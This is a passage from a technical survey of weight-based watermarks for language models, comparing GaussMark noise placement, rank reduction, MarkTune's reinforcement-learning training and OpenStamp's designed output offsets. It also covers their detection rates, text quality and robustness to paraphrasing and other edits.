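| Marked matrix in Phi3.5-Mini | Noise variance σ² | Median p-value | GSM8K score |
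|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, down | 10⁻³ | 0.0002 | 85.5% |
| Layer 30, down | 10⁻³ | 0.0001 | 79.3% |
| Layer 31, down | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 | 84.7% |
| Layer 25, gate and up combined | 10⁻³ | 0.0001 | 82.2% |
| Layer 31, gate and up combined | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 86.1% |

Layers 20 and 30 received the same noise and were about equally detectable, but their scores differ by six points, or about four standard errors. This is good evidence that location changes the trade-off between quality and detection. The down matrix of layer 31 needs only a thirtieth of layer 20's variance for the same detection, and at that level it shows no measurable loss in quality. It would be a poor choice if judged by noise tolerance alone, because its score drops to 77.0 percent at a variance of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

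Neighbouring layers can respond very differently to noise. Noise in the down matrix of layer 28 left Phi's score at about 85 percent at every variance tested. In layer 29, raising the variance from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ lowered the score from 84.0 to 73.1 percent and only improved the p-value from 0.027 to 0.012. A few very sensitive directions in layer 29 might explain this, but a developer would have to test the layer to find out.

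In Llama's gate matrices, detection hardly depends on depth. At a variance of 10⁻⁴, the median p-values for the tested layers from 10 to 30 all lie between 0.004 and 0.009. Layer 31 is again the exception, with a p-value of 0.0001. If a middle layer tolerates more noise than layer 30 at similar detectability, it is the better place for the watermark.

### Noise on the output layer

Block and colleagues also tried the final layer, which computes the logits. The watermark was either almost undetectable or did unacceptable damage, so they dropped the layer from their experiments.

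The damage probably comes from the way noise in the output matrix spreads over the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the matrix, so random noise shifts every token's score independently, including the scores of tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 2, the combined probability of many unlikely tokens rises about sevenfold relative to a likely token whose score doesn't move. Noise in an inner matrix reaches the scores through the unchanged output matrix, so tokens with similar rows, which often have similar meanings, tend to move together. A breakdown of the linear approximation is an unlikely cause of the damage, because no later layers distort the effect of noise in the output matrix, so the linear-softmax theory fits this layer better than any other.

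Zhao and colleagues provide a related comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base. They gave the model an output bias vector and added noise to it, following the scheme of Christ and colleagues:

| Where the noise goes | Detection power at a 1% false positive rate | Perplexity (4.92 without a watermark) |
|---|---|---|
| Output biases, strength 0.1 | 2.6% | 5.17 |
| Output biases, strength 0.3 | 30.8% | 5.25 |
| Output biases, strength 0.6 | 88.4% | 5.60 |
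| Up matrix of layer 28 (GaussMark) | 78.8% | 5.16 |

At similar perplexity, noise in the inner matrix was far easier to detect than noise in the output layer. The two schemes use different detectors, so the noise's location may not explain the whole difference. The output layer can still carry a watermark if the developer designs the weight changes, as OpenStamp does, instead of drawing them at random.

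### Leaving the largest components alone

Even within one matrix, some directions may tolerate noise better than others. Block and colleagues drew on research by Sharma and colleagues suggesting that the largest components of a weight matrix do most of the work, while the smaller ones resemble noise. They therefore tried a rank-reduced version of GaussMark:

1. The developer decomposes the chosen matrix W into components, W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest. Each component takes the part of the input along direction vᵢ, multiplies it by sᵢ and sends the result out along uᵢ. This is the matrix's singular value decomposition.
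2. The developer picks a number k and leaves the top k components untouched.
3. The developer draws Gaussian noise, removes the part that acts in the top k directions, and adds the rest to W.
4. To test a text, the developer computes the gradient for W as before and projects it onto the same remaining subspace. The projected gradient replaces g in both the numerator and the denominator of ψ.

A two-by-two matrix shows what changes, here with the projection on the input side:

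| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Larger component | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Smaller component | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Noise as drawn | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Noise after projection | 0.2, −0.2 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| Watermarked W | 5.2, 2.8 | 2.9, 5.1 |

The larger component responds to inputs along (1, 1). Each row of the projected noise sums to zero, so the input (1, 1) still gives (8, 8). The input (1, −1) now gives (2.4, −2.2) instead of (2, −2). The projection also reduces the free numbers in the noise from four to two.

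The false positive rate stays exact because the projected key is still Gaussian within its subspace and independent of any unrelated text. The developer also has to project the gradient in the denominator, since dividing by its full length would make every score too small and reduce detection power.

Protecting the top components should let the developer raise σ, provided that the model's inputs lie mostly along those directions. But it also lowers the marked dimension d and shortens the gradient. If a text's gradient in the example has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3), the projection cuts its length from 3.87 to 2.92. To first order, these effects cancel. For example, if the protected directions accounted for three quarters of the divergence, the projection would halve the shift in ψ, and doubling σ would restore both the shift and the divergence. The method therefore helps only if a nat of divergence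 in the remaining directions does less harm, which has to be tested by experiment. If the remaining directions had no influence on the output, noise there would do no harm, but it also couldn't be detected in text.

The smaller components seem to matter. In a variant, Block and colleagues replaced them with noise. Detection and SuperGLUE scores improved, but the model did extremely badly on AlpacaEval.

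### What rank reduction gained

The clearest results are GSM8K scores with noise in the down matrix of layer 31:

| Model (score without watermark) | Components left out | σ² = 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini (84.2%) | 0 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 65.6% |
| | 512 | 84.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| | 1,024 | 85.1% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
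| Mistral-7B (42.9%) | 0 | 37.1% | 33.1% | 21.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | 1,024 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 36.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B (63.0%) | 0 | 52.7% | 45.9% | 37.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| | 1,024 | 55.8% | 50.2% | 42.3% | 24.5% | 0% |

With noise kept out of 1,024 components, Phi could tolerate roughly five times the variance for the same score. The matrix has 3,072 components, so a one-sided projection like the one in the example removes at most a third of the noise. If every direction were equally sensitive, the tolerable variance would rise by at most half. Noise in the protected directions was therefore unusually harmful.

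The harm extended beyond the very largest components, though. At a variance of 3 × 10⁻⁴, leaving out the top 64 components raised Phi's score by only one point, while leaving out 1,024 instead of 512 raised it by four. For Llama, layer 31 remained a poor choice for noise no matter which components the developer left out.

These curves compare settings at equal variance, not at equal detection power. Block and colleagues found that leaving out more components also made the watermark harder to detect at a given variance. The table therefore shows that σ can rise, but not how much of the gain remains once detection returns to its earlier level.

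Their final settings leave this question open too. They left out 1,024 components in Mistral (the up matrix of layer 30), 512 in Llama (the down matrix of layer 29) and 1,024 in Phi (the combined gate and up matrix of layer 31). All three layers differ from those chosen for plain GaussMark. The variance was the same as before for Mistral and about a third of its earlier value for Llama and Phi.

| Model | GSM8K: base, plain, rank-reduced | AlpacaEval win rate against base: plain, rank-reduced | Rise in perplexity on human text: plain, rank-reduced |
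|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.0%, 61.1%, 61.3% | 45%, 47% | 6.4%, 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.9%, 43.2%, 42.5% | 50%, 50% | 1.9%, 2.1% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 84.2%, 85.5%, 85.4% | 49%, 47% | 2.2%, 2.3% |

The benchmark differences between the plain and rank-reduced versions are all small enough to be due to chance. The rank-reduced models' SuperGLUE averages were within a point of the base models'. The perplexity figures come from the cross-entropy results, which improved clearly only for Llama.

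Part of Llama's improvement may come from a weaker watermark. By the same rough estimate, the divergence over 200 tokens is 12.4 nats for the plain version and 3.8 for the rank-reduced version, which would lower the shift in ψ from 5.0 to 2.8. For Phi, the layer sweep allows a direct comparison because it includes plain noise in the same matrix at the same variance. Phi scored 86.1 percent on GSM8K with that noise, so there was no loss for rank reduction to repair.

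With rank reduction, the watermark was also generally less robust than plain GaussMark to random insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. Block and colleagues leave open whether the projection itself or the particular settings caused this. The cause can't be determined from their data because the two versions used different layers, matrices and variances.

### Up matrices and down matrices

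Zhao and colleagues searched for places to put GaussMark's noise before developing their own training method. They compared nearby late layers, using 500 prompts for each:

| Model (perplexity without watermark) | Marked matrix | Detection power at a 1% false positive rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (4.92) | Layer 26, up | 82.2% | 5.28 |
| | Layer 28, up | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| | Layer 30, up | 80.8% | 5.47 |
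| | Layer 28, down | 61.0% | 5.66 |
| Llama2-7B (6.55) | Layer 28, up | 65.0% | 6.70 |
| | Layer 30, up | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| | Layer 30, down | 58.6% | 7.12 |

The up matrices are hard to rank, because those with better detection mostly have higher perplexity. The down matrices are worse on both measures. In Qwen's layer 28, moving the noise from the up matrix to the down matrix lowered detection power by 18 points and raised perplexity by another 0.5. The table has only one result per matrix, so the noise in the down matrices may have been past the point where more noise weakens detection. Testing each matrix at several values of σ would show whether it was.

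The layer's structure may explain the difference. Noise in the up matrix passes through the gate, which suppresses it in units inactive in the current context, and then through the unchanged down matrix. Noise in the down matrix goes straight into the model's running representation, in directions the layer may not normally use. But this isn't a general rule, since Block and colleagues chose a down matrix for Phi3.5-Mini.

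Searching each model separately is practical. Zhao and colleagues needed 66 minutes for Qwen and 41 for Llama2 on one H200 processor. The search would take longer if it also ran benchmarks on every candidate.

### Choosing weights by sensitivity in 2026

Two methods from 2026 select weights by measuring the weights' effects, though neither uses GaussMark's random noise. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) watermark mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. They train three experts to favour tokens on a secret green list. No training setting they tried produced a usable watermark in experts from the early and middle layers, so they choose experts from the second half of the model.

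Within a layer, the method ranks experts by how often the router uses them and picks one from the middle fifth. A rarely used expert affects too few tokens, and a very popular one handles inputs too varied for it to learn a consistent bias. Across eight models, the watermark was detectable in 92.5 percent of 300-token texts at a 1 percent false positive rate. Perplexity rose by 14 percent, while average benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

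The failure in middle layers is consistent with the GaussMark sweep. A green-list watermark has to favour particular tokens, so a bias added in an early layer must persist through every later layer. GaussMark's noise doesn't have to favour particular tokens, because its detector computes the noise's effect on each text.

*LineageMark* (2026) marks weights for an owner who can inspect the suspect model. It uses a Fisher matrix to find directions that matter to the model's function, and a second matrix to measure how strongly compression-like disturbances affect each direction. Rank reduction does nearly the opposite, steering noise away from the directions presumed most important. Favoring important directions suits an ownership mark because a thief who disturbs them also damages the stolen model.

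For a watermark that a developer reads from text, Fisher information alone can't identify the best weights, because it predicts how much divergence the noise will cause but not how harmful it will be. Block and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which trace what parts of a network do, to find a subnetwork that is relevant or irrelevant to performance, then adding noise only there.

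## December 2025: MarkTune trains the model around the noise

GaussMark's noise is random even if the developer picks the matrix carefully, so the developer has to accept its effect on the text. MarkTune, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2025, keeps GaussMark's Gaussian key and test but also trains the model to produce text that scores higher on the test, with a penalty that limits the loss of quality.

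### Why stay close to the base model?

Zhao and colleagues look for a better trade-off by using the fact that the base model is imperfect. Its weights, θ, differ from θ*, the weights that would best match good text. The quality of a watermarked model depends on how far its weights are from θ*, while detection depends on how far they are from θ. A developer could therefore look for weights that are far from θ in a direction the test detects, but close enough to θ* that the model still writes well.

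This is an argument that suitable weights may exist. Whether training can find them is a matter for experiment.

### The training procedure

1. The developer draws a key and adds it to one matrix, as in GaussMark, but with weaker noise. Relative to the typical size of the marked weights, σ is 0.6 for Qwen3-4B-Base (GaussMark used 1.0) and 0.8 for Llama2-7B (GaussMark used 1.2).
2. The developer stores an untouched copy of the base model. This copy supplies the gradient g in ψ, during training and in all later tests.
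3. The model in training receives passages of 64 to 256 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and writes eight continuations of each, up to 256 tokens long.
4. The developer computes ψ for every continuation, without the prompt, and uses it as the reward.
5. An update to the weights makes high-scoring continuations more probable, subject to a penalty for lost quality. The updated model then writes new continuations, and the cycle repeats for 200 steps with Qwen and 300 with Llama2.

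In symbols, training maximises

E[ψ(y)] − λL,

where the average runs over texts y that the model in training writes. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty L. By default, L is the model's cross-entropy per token on human text from OpenWebText. The alternative is the KL divergence of the model in training from a larger model of the same family, Qwen3-8B or Llama2-13B. Neither penalty mentions the base model.

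*Learning to Watermark LLM-Generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yao and Liu, 2024) had already used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to watermark a model. The method trains a detector and the language model in turns, so that each adapts to the other. A learned detector has no known distribution of scores on unwatermarked text, whereas ψ does. Zhao and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they could not train it to detect much watermarked text.

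### One update with four samples

The score of a given text can't change during training, because the key and the base model stay the same. Training can only change how often the model writes high-scoring texts. MarkTune uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several texts written for the same prompt. Suppose there are four:

| Continuation | ψ | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
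|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.18 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.39 |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.57 |

Each text's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, which is 1.27 here. The update makes D more probable and A and B less probable, and C has no effect. Comparing texts within a group removes the influence of the prompt. An open-ended prompt may lead to high scores for all four continuations, which doesn't help determine which one the model should write more often.

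A cap limits the size of each update. Let ρ be the probability of a text under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. For a text with advantage A, GRPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range by the nearest end of it. If ε is 0.2, continuation D contributes nothing further once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and continuation A nothing further once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. The quality penalty enters the same update.

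The reward is the average score, which does not quite match what the developer wants. Raising ψ from 6 to 7 increases the reward as much as raising it from 2 to 3, but only the second change moves a text past the 1 percent threshold of 2.33.

### Why the false positive rate stays exact

GaussMark's proof also holds for MarkTune on any text that didn't come from the watermarked model. The test relies on the key being independent of that text, which remains true even though the key influences every step of training. Training changes only the model that writes the watermarked text, and the detector still computes its gradient from the untouched base model.

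MarkTune also has the weakness of a single fixed key, which can raise or lower the scores of many human texts together. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) reports that GaussMark's correlations across datasets are relatively weak, so a key that produces few false positives on news could still flag too many student essays. With MarkTune, a developer should check the key before training, because replacing a bad one afterwards means training again.

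### What the theory explains

Zhao and colleagues offer two arguments for why MarkTune should beat GaussMark. One uses the linear-softmax model, in which a response y has probability proportional to exp⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ for fixed features φ. A standard result gives the distribution that maximises an average reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference q. It is proportional to

q(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

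If the ideal model θ* is the reference and ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the reward, the optimum is proportional to exp⟨θ* + ξ/λ, φ(x, y)⟩, because g in this model equals φ(x, y) minus an average that is the same for every response. GaussMark adds the key ξ to the base weights θ, while MarkTune in effect adds a multiple of ξ to the better weights θ*.

The argument assumes that θ* exists within the linear-softmax family and that training reaches its optimum, and it ignores the division by ‖g‖ in ψ. The penalty must also measure the divergence of the trained model from the ideal one, but cross-entropy on human text, the default in the experiments, corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction. The first version of the paper wrongly treated the two as equal up to a constant. The revised version states that its result for the KL penalty doesn't guarantee anything about the models trained with cross-entropy.

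The experiments are also far from meeting the assumption that training reaches the optimum. With λ = 0.01, raising average ψ by one point improves the objective as written as much as lowering cross-entropy by 100 nats per token. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would have a cross-entropy of only 12 nats per token. Training to the optimum would therefore give quality almost no weight. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes this balance somewhat, but the models probably stay good mainly because training is short. Zhao and colleagues trace MarkTune's trade-off curve by varying the number of training steps, from 50 to 500 for Qwen.

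The other argument does fit the cross-entropy penalty. It looks at a small change δ to the weights around θ*. Because θ* minimises the cross-entropy, the slope there is zero, and the cross-entropy rises only by ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix at θ*. The average reward rises in proportion to δ, by a·δ for some slope a. The best change is then

δ = F⁻¹a/λ.

With κ = 1/λ and C = aᵀF⁻¹a, the reward grows by κC and the cross-entropy by κ²C/2. Halving λ doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, so when κ is small, the cross-entropy rises much less than the reward.

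This requires a smooth model, a starting point near θ*, an F that can be inverted in the relevant directions, and a small κ. Even then, it concerns the average score, not the share of texts that score above a threshold. The revised version states that a higher average need not mean higher detection power, and adds the assumption that the score distribution shifts up without changing shape.

A more serious limitation is that GaussMark scales in the same way. Its average score grows with σ and its expected divergence with σ², so this scaling can't be what sets MarkTune apart. Within the linear-softmax model, the slope a for the reward ⟨ξ, g⟩ is Fξ, so the best change, F⁻¹a/λ, is ξ/λ. Training would add a multiple of the key to θ* and leave every unmarked weight at its value there. Both arguments therefore predict an improvement only if θ* is noticeably better than the base model.

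### Results on news and questions

The tests covered two tasks: continuing news articles and answering questions from ELI5, a set of questions that ask for long plain-language explanations. Each task used 500 prompts and responses of 200 tokens. Both tasks differ from OpenWebText, the training corpus. The tests measured perplexity with a larger model of the same family. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, with 1 as the best score.

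| Model and task | Detection at a 1% false positive rate: GaussMark, MarkTune | Perplexity: unwatermarked, GaussMark, MarkTune | MAUVE: unwatermarked, GaussMark, MarkTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, news | 78.8%, 96.4% | 4.92, 5.16, 5.04 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, questions | 73.4%, 94.2% | 2.67, 2.83, 2.78 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.93 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 71.2%, 98.2% | 6.55, 6.78, 6.75 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 |
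| Llama2-7B, questions | 62.2%, 93.0% | 7.86, 8.13, 8.19 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.96 |

MarkTune's gains in detection over GaussMark, between 18 and 31 points, are far too large to be chance, but the differences in perplexity could be. On Qwen's news texts, perplexity varies so much from text to text that the gap of 0.12 is only about 1.3 standard errors, and on Llama2 the two methods are nearly level. The safe conclusion is that MarkTune greatly improves detection at about the same perplexity. The error bars cover only variation between texts, not how much the results would change with another key or another training run.

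Increasing GaussMark's noise on Qwen from σ = 1.0 to 1.6 brought detection to 97.0 percent, about the same as MarkTune's, but it also raised perplexity to 5.79. That is 18 percent above the unwatermarked model's, compared with 2 percent for MarkTune.

At a stricter false positive rate of 0.01 percent, MarkTune detected 80.0 percent of Qwen's news texts, compared with 48.4 percent for GaussMark. The median p-value fell from about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with GaussMark to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ with MarkTune, which corresponds to a rise in the median ψ from 3.7 to 4.7. If MarkTune's scores were spread as widely as GaussMark's, a median of 4.7 would give only about 92 percent detection at the 1 percent false positive rate. MarkTune reached 96.4 percent, so training probably also raised the lowest scores closer to the rest.

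Google's SynthID, which needs control of the sampling program, was still slightly ahead on news, with 98.6 percent on Qwen at a perplexity of 5.05 and 99.4 percent on Llama2 at 6.73. For an open-weight model, the fairer comparison is with a model trained to imitate a green-list watermark, which reached 76.2 percent on Qwen at a perplexity of 5.54.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). Accuracy on MMLU barely changed under any of the three weight watermarks they compared. On GSM8K and MBPP, MarkTune came first or second and clearly improved on GaussMark, most of all on MBPP. This fits the idea that GaussMark's stronger noise does damage that doesn't show up in perplexity on news.

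Training on four H200 processors took about 8 hours for Qwen and 13.5 for Llama2, or 32 and 54 processor-hours. This is trivial compared with the compute needed to train the base model. It matters more to a developer who wants a separate key for each customer, because MarkTune needs a new training run for each key, while GaussMark needs only a new set of random numbers.

### Paraphrasing and other edits

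People edit machine-written text, and someone who wants to hide its origin will have another program rewrite it. On Qwen's news texts, detection at a 1 percent false positive rate was:

| Edit | GaussMark | MarkTune | SynthID | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Random deletion of 20% of words | 36.6% | 48.4% | 89.0% | 94.8% |
| Synonyms for 20% of words | 38.4% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
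| Mild paraphrase | 43.8% | 85.2% | 57.6% | 74.8% |
| Strong paraphrase | 13.8% | 25.4% | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| Translation into French and back | 57.4% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 84.6% |

The paraphrases came from Dipper, a language model built for rewriting. Results on Llama2 were similar, with MarkTune at 83.6 percent and GaussMark at 24.0 percent after mild paraphrase.

MarkTune's watermark survives a mild paraphrase much better than the deletion of a few words, even though the paraphrase changed about 44 percent of the tokens. This is probably because random deletions leave broken sentences, which lengthen the gradient and shrink ψ, as text from a badly damaged model does. The paraphrased text stays fluent, with a perplexity of 6.2, compared with 19.4 after the deletions. Zhao and colleagues consider random deletion an unrealistic attack because it leaves the text so broken. That is fair, but it is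 also the kind of test on which their method does worst.

MarkTune's stronger signal doesn't seem to explain all of its advantage under paraphrase. Judging from the detection rates, the mild paraphrase cut GaussMark's median score by very roughly 45 percent. The same proportional loss would have left MarkTune with a detection rate of about 60 percent, but the measured rate was 85 percent. Training rewards whole texts, so it may have put more of the signal into choices that a rewrite preserves, such as what to mention next. Nobody has tested this, and Zhao and colleagues caution that the rewriting programs changed some methods' texts more than others.

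Replacing or deleting only 10 percent of words also lowered MarkTune's score to 76.6 percent. In the same series, GaussMark scored 84.2 percent after 2 percent random insertions, compared with 78.8 percent on unedited text. Random insertions are unlikely to strengthen a watermark, so differences of a few points between runs are not very reliable.

### Which part of the training produces the gain

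Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen with parts of the method removed or replaced. All the results are for news texts:

| Model | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatermarked | – | 4.92 | 4% | 0.98 |
| Unwatermarked, trained on human text only | – | 4.97 | 3% | 0.98 |
| GaussMark, σ = 1.6 | 97.0% | 5.79 | 5% | 0.93 |
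| GaussMark, σ = 1.6, then 1,000 steps on human text only | 72.6% | 5.37 | 3% | 0.95 |
| MarkTune, default (λ = 0.01) | 96.4% | 5.04 | 3% | 0.97 |
| MarkTune, λ = 0.05 | 90.2% | 4.97 | 3% | 0.97 |
| MarkTune, no quality penalty | 99.2% | 5.88 | 6% | 0.89 |
| MarkTune, KL from stronger model, λ = 0.005 | 93.0% | 5.36 | 6% | 0.95 |
| MarkTune, KL from stronger model, λ = 0.01 | 85.4% | 5.13 | 4% | 0.97 |
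| MarkTune, KL from base model, matched for quality | 79.6% | 5.09 | 3% | 0.98 |
| MarkTune, KL from base model, matched for detection | 94.0% | 5.46 | 3% | 0.94 |
| No initial noise, λ = 0.01 | 95.2% | 6.21 | 16% | 0.81 |
| No initial noise, λ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 5.01 | 4% | 0.97 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does not explain any of the gain on these measures, because training the unwatermarked model on the same human text for the same 200 steps left perplexity slightly higher and MAUVE unchanged. The default MarkTune model's perplexity is only 1.4 percent higher than that of this control. With λ = 0.05, the two perplexities are equal, and the test still detects 90 percent of texts.

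The control result doesn't fit the theory well. If training in effect adds the key to better weights than the base model's, training without the key should reach those weights and write better text, but it didn't. The measures may have missed an improvement, since perplexity under an outside model mainly measures how predictable the text is. Zhao and colleagues reply that the human text only has to limit the loss of quality and need not improve the model. That reasonably describes the method, but it gives up the main reason in the linear-softmax argument for expecting an advantage over GaussMark.

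Repairing the damage from the noise isn't enough without the reward for ψ. In an abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Zhao and colleagues credited the gain to changes in the unmarked weights that maintain quality. But in the experiment, adding strong noise and then training on human text alone weakened the watermark faster than it restored the text. After 1,000 steps, the model was worse on both detection and perplexity than plain GaussMark with σ = 1.0 and no training.

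The penalty also matters a great deal. When it was KL divergence from the base model, MarkTune hardly improved on GaussMark at similar quality. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their argument that the base model is the wrong standard, but replacing that penalty with cross-entropy on human text changes both the standard of comparison and the direction of the divergence. Runs that used a stronger model as the standard kept the direction the same, and they traced nearly the same curve as runs that used the base model. Detection was 93.0 percent at a perplexity of 5.36 with the stronger model and 94.0 percent at 5.46 with the base model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using cross-entropy, whether or not the base model is a good standard.

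A calculation shows why the direction could matter so much. If the base model matched human writing perfectly, and a test flagged 80 percent of watermarked texts and 0.01 percent of human ones, as MarkTune's does, the watermarked model's divergence from the base model would be at least 6.9 nats per text. Cross-entropy on human text need rise by only 1.6 nats, or 0.008 per token over 200 tokens. Cross-entropy stays low as long as the model still finds human text plausible, so it rises little if the model often writes in some narrow style that humans rarely use. A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model increases sharply when the model does this.

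This freedom has a drawback, because the narrow style may be bad writing. If a model wrote rubbish a tenth of the time, its cross-entropy would rise by at most 0.11 nats per human text. Something like this happened when Zhao and colleagues left out the initial noise and kept λ at 0.01. The test detected 95.2 percent of the texts, but 16 percent of three-token sequences were repeats. Raising λ to 0.1 stopped the repetition but lowered detection to 81.2 percent. Starting with weak noise avoided the problem, perhaps because the noise gives training a direction that already works. The reward is only one number per text, so 200 steps with 64 prompts and eight continuations per prompt provide about 100,000 numbers for adjusting billions of weights.

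The reward can be a green-list score instead of ψ. Trained this way, the model reached 90.6 percent detection at a perplexity of 5.09, while an ordinary green-list watermark applied during sampling with δ = 0.8 reached 86.1 percent at 5.14. The improvement is modest, but the weights now carry a signal that normally depends on the sampling program.

Two further experiments could show how much of MarkTune's advantage the argument about θ* explains. One would add GaussMark's noise to the model trained only on human text, which is the case the linear-softmax argument describes. The other would keep the cross-entropy penalty but compute it on text written by the base model. If MarkTune worked as well with that text as with human text, none of its advantage would come from using a better standard than the base model.

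## August 2026: designed weight changes in place of random noise

MarkTune trains a model around random noise, but two schemes from 2026 add no noise to the weights. In both, the developer decides how the text should change, then computes or trains weights that produce that change. The argument for this approach is that random noise makes the watermark too hard to detect for the amount of quality it sacrifices. The noise disturbs whatever the marked matrix affects, and the developer can only look for a matrix where the damage is small.

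To reach 99 percent power at a 1 percent false positive rate, Gaussian noise needs at most about 2.4 times the minimum divergence. A designed change must therefore improve on it mainly by doing less harm to output quality per nat of divergence, or by having a better detector.

### How OpenStamp builds its offset

Bakshi and colleagues change only the output matrix U, which turns the hidden state h (the numbers that summarise the context so far) into one logit per token. They add an offset to it:

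ΔW = GSP

1. P converts the hidden state so that contexts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Bakshi and colleagues train it on 1.5 million samples of web text, using a separate embedding model to judge which passages are alike.
2. S selects a green list. The developer sorts the converted hidden states into clusters and fits S by regression, so that its output is close to 1 for a state's own cluster and close to 0 for the others. The experiments use 254 clusters.
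3. G raises the selected tokens. A random number generator with a secret seed puts a quarter of the vocabulary on each cluster's list. The matching column of G holds δ for those tokens and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and four next tokens are plausible. P halves the first number and divides the second by five, which gives (1, 0.2). S has the rows (0.7, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), so its output is (0.8, 0.2), mostly list 1 with a little of list 2. With δ = 1:

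| Token | On list 1 | On list 2 | Added to logit | Base probability | Watermarked probability | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shares | yes | no | 0.8 | 40% | 47% | 0.16 |
| stocks | no | yes | 0.2 | 30% | 19% | −0.44 |
| prices | yes | yes | 1.0 | 20% | 29% | 0.36 |
| markets | no | no | 0 | 10% | 5% | −0.64 |

The developer multiplies the three matrices together once, before release. In this example, this adds (0.35, 0.1) to the row for "shares" in the output matrix, and 0.35 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 gives the 0.8 in the table. The published model keeps its size and architecture and runs on ordinary code.

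The green lists are still random, and at a single position a random list provides about as much evidence per nat as Gaussian shifts of the same variance. The designed parts are P and S, which determine when each list applies and keep the shifts roughly between 0 and δ.

Using many lists also hides the key from anyone who only counts tokens. If the clusters are about equally common, a token's average shift across all contexts varies between tokens by only about 0.03δ, compared with 0.5 or more in Christ and colleagues' bias-noise scheme.

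An attacker with the published weights could instead try to rebuild the clusters and then work out each list. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the clustering with different data and a different random start. The new assignments agreed only moderately with the originals, scoring 0.37 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This mismatch makes the attack harder, but an attacker who recovers part of the clustering may still learn part of the key.

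### The likelihood-ratio detector

OpenStamp's detector averages the last column of the table over the tokens of a text:

LLR = (1/T) Σ ln( p_watermarked(xₜ) / p_base(xₜ) )

The two models share every layer except the output matrix, so one forward pass gives both probabilities. Unlike GaussMark's test, this one needs no gradient. The detector doesn't need the prompt either, because leaving it out changes the scores only slightly, near the start of the text.

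If every position in a 200-token text were like the example, watermarked texts would score 0.057 on average and the base model's texts −0.062, each with a standard deviation of about 0.025. A threshold of −0.002 would flag 1 percent of the base model's texts and more than 99 percent of the watermarked ones. The divergence would be about 11.5 nats per text, close to the divergence theoretically needed to get the same result with Gaussian noise.

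The selector usually mixes several lists, and the likelihood ratio uses the whole mixture. When Bakshi and colleagues counted only hits on the strongest list, as an ordinary green-list test does, detection fell from 100 to 86 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, and to 51 percent at 0.1 percent.

### Detection and quality

Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with GaussMark, with Christ and colleagues' scheme, and with distilled green lists, in which a model is trained to imitate a green-list watermark. They varied each method's strength on Llama-2-7B, using 200-token news continuations. At a perplexity of about 13.3, OpenStamp's detector identified at least 99.9 percent of watermarked texts at a 1 percent false positive rate. Detection rates for GaussMark and the distilled green lists were 45 to 55 percent at comparable perplexity.

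They then fixed one strength for each method and tested other kinds of text at a 0.1 percent false positive rate. The figures are means and standard deviations over three random seeds:

| Watermark | Scientific papers, Llama-2-7B | Scientific papers, Mistral-7B | Books, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
| Christ and colleagues' scheme | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 98.7 ± 1.3% | 99.7 ± 0.3% |
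| Distilled green lists | 88.6 ± 7.6% | 98.3 ± 1.1% | 92.7 ± 3.5% |
| GaussMark | 64.4 ± 27.8% | 39.5 ± 12.6% | 84.7 ± 7.6% |

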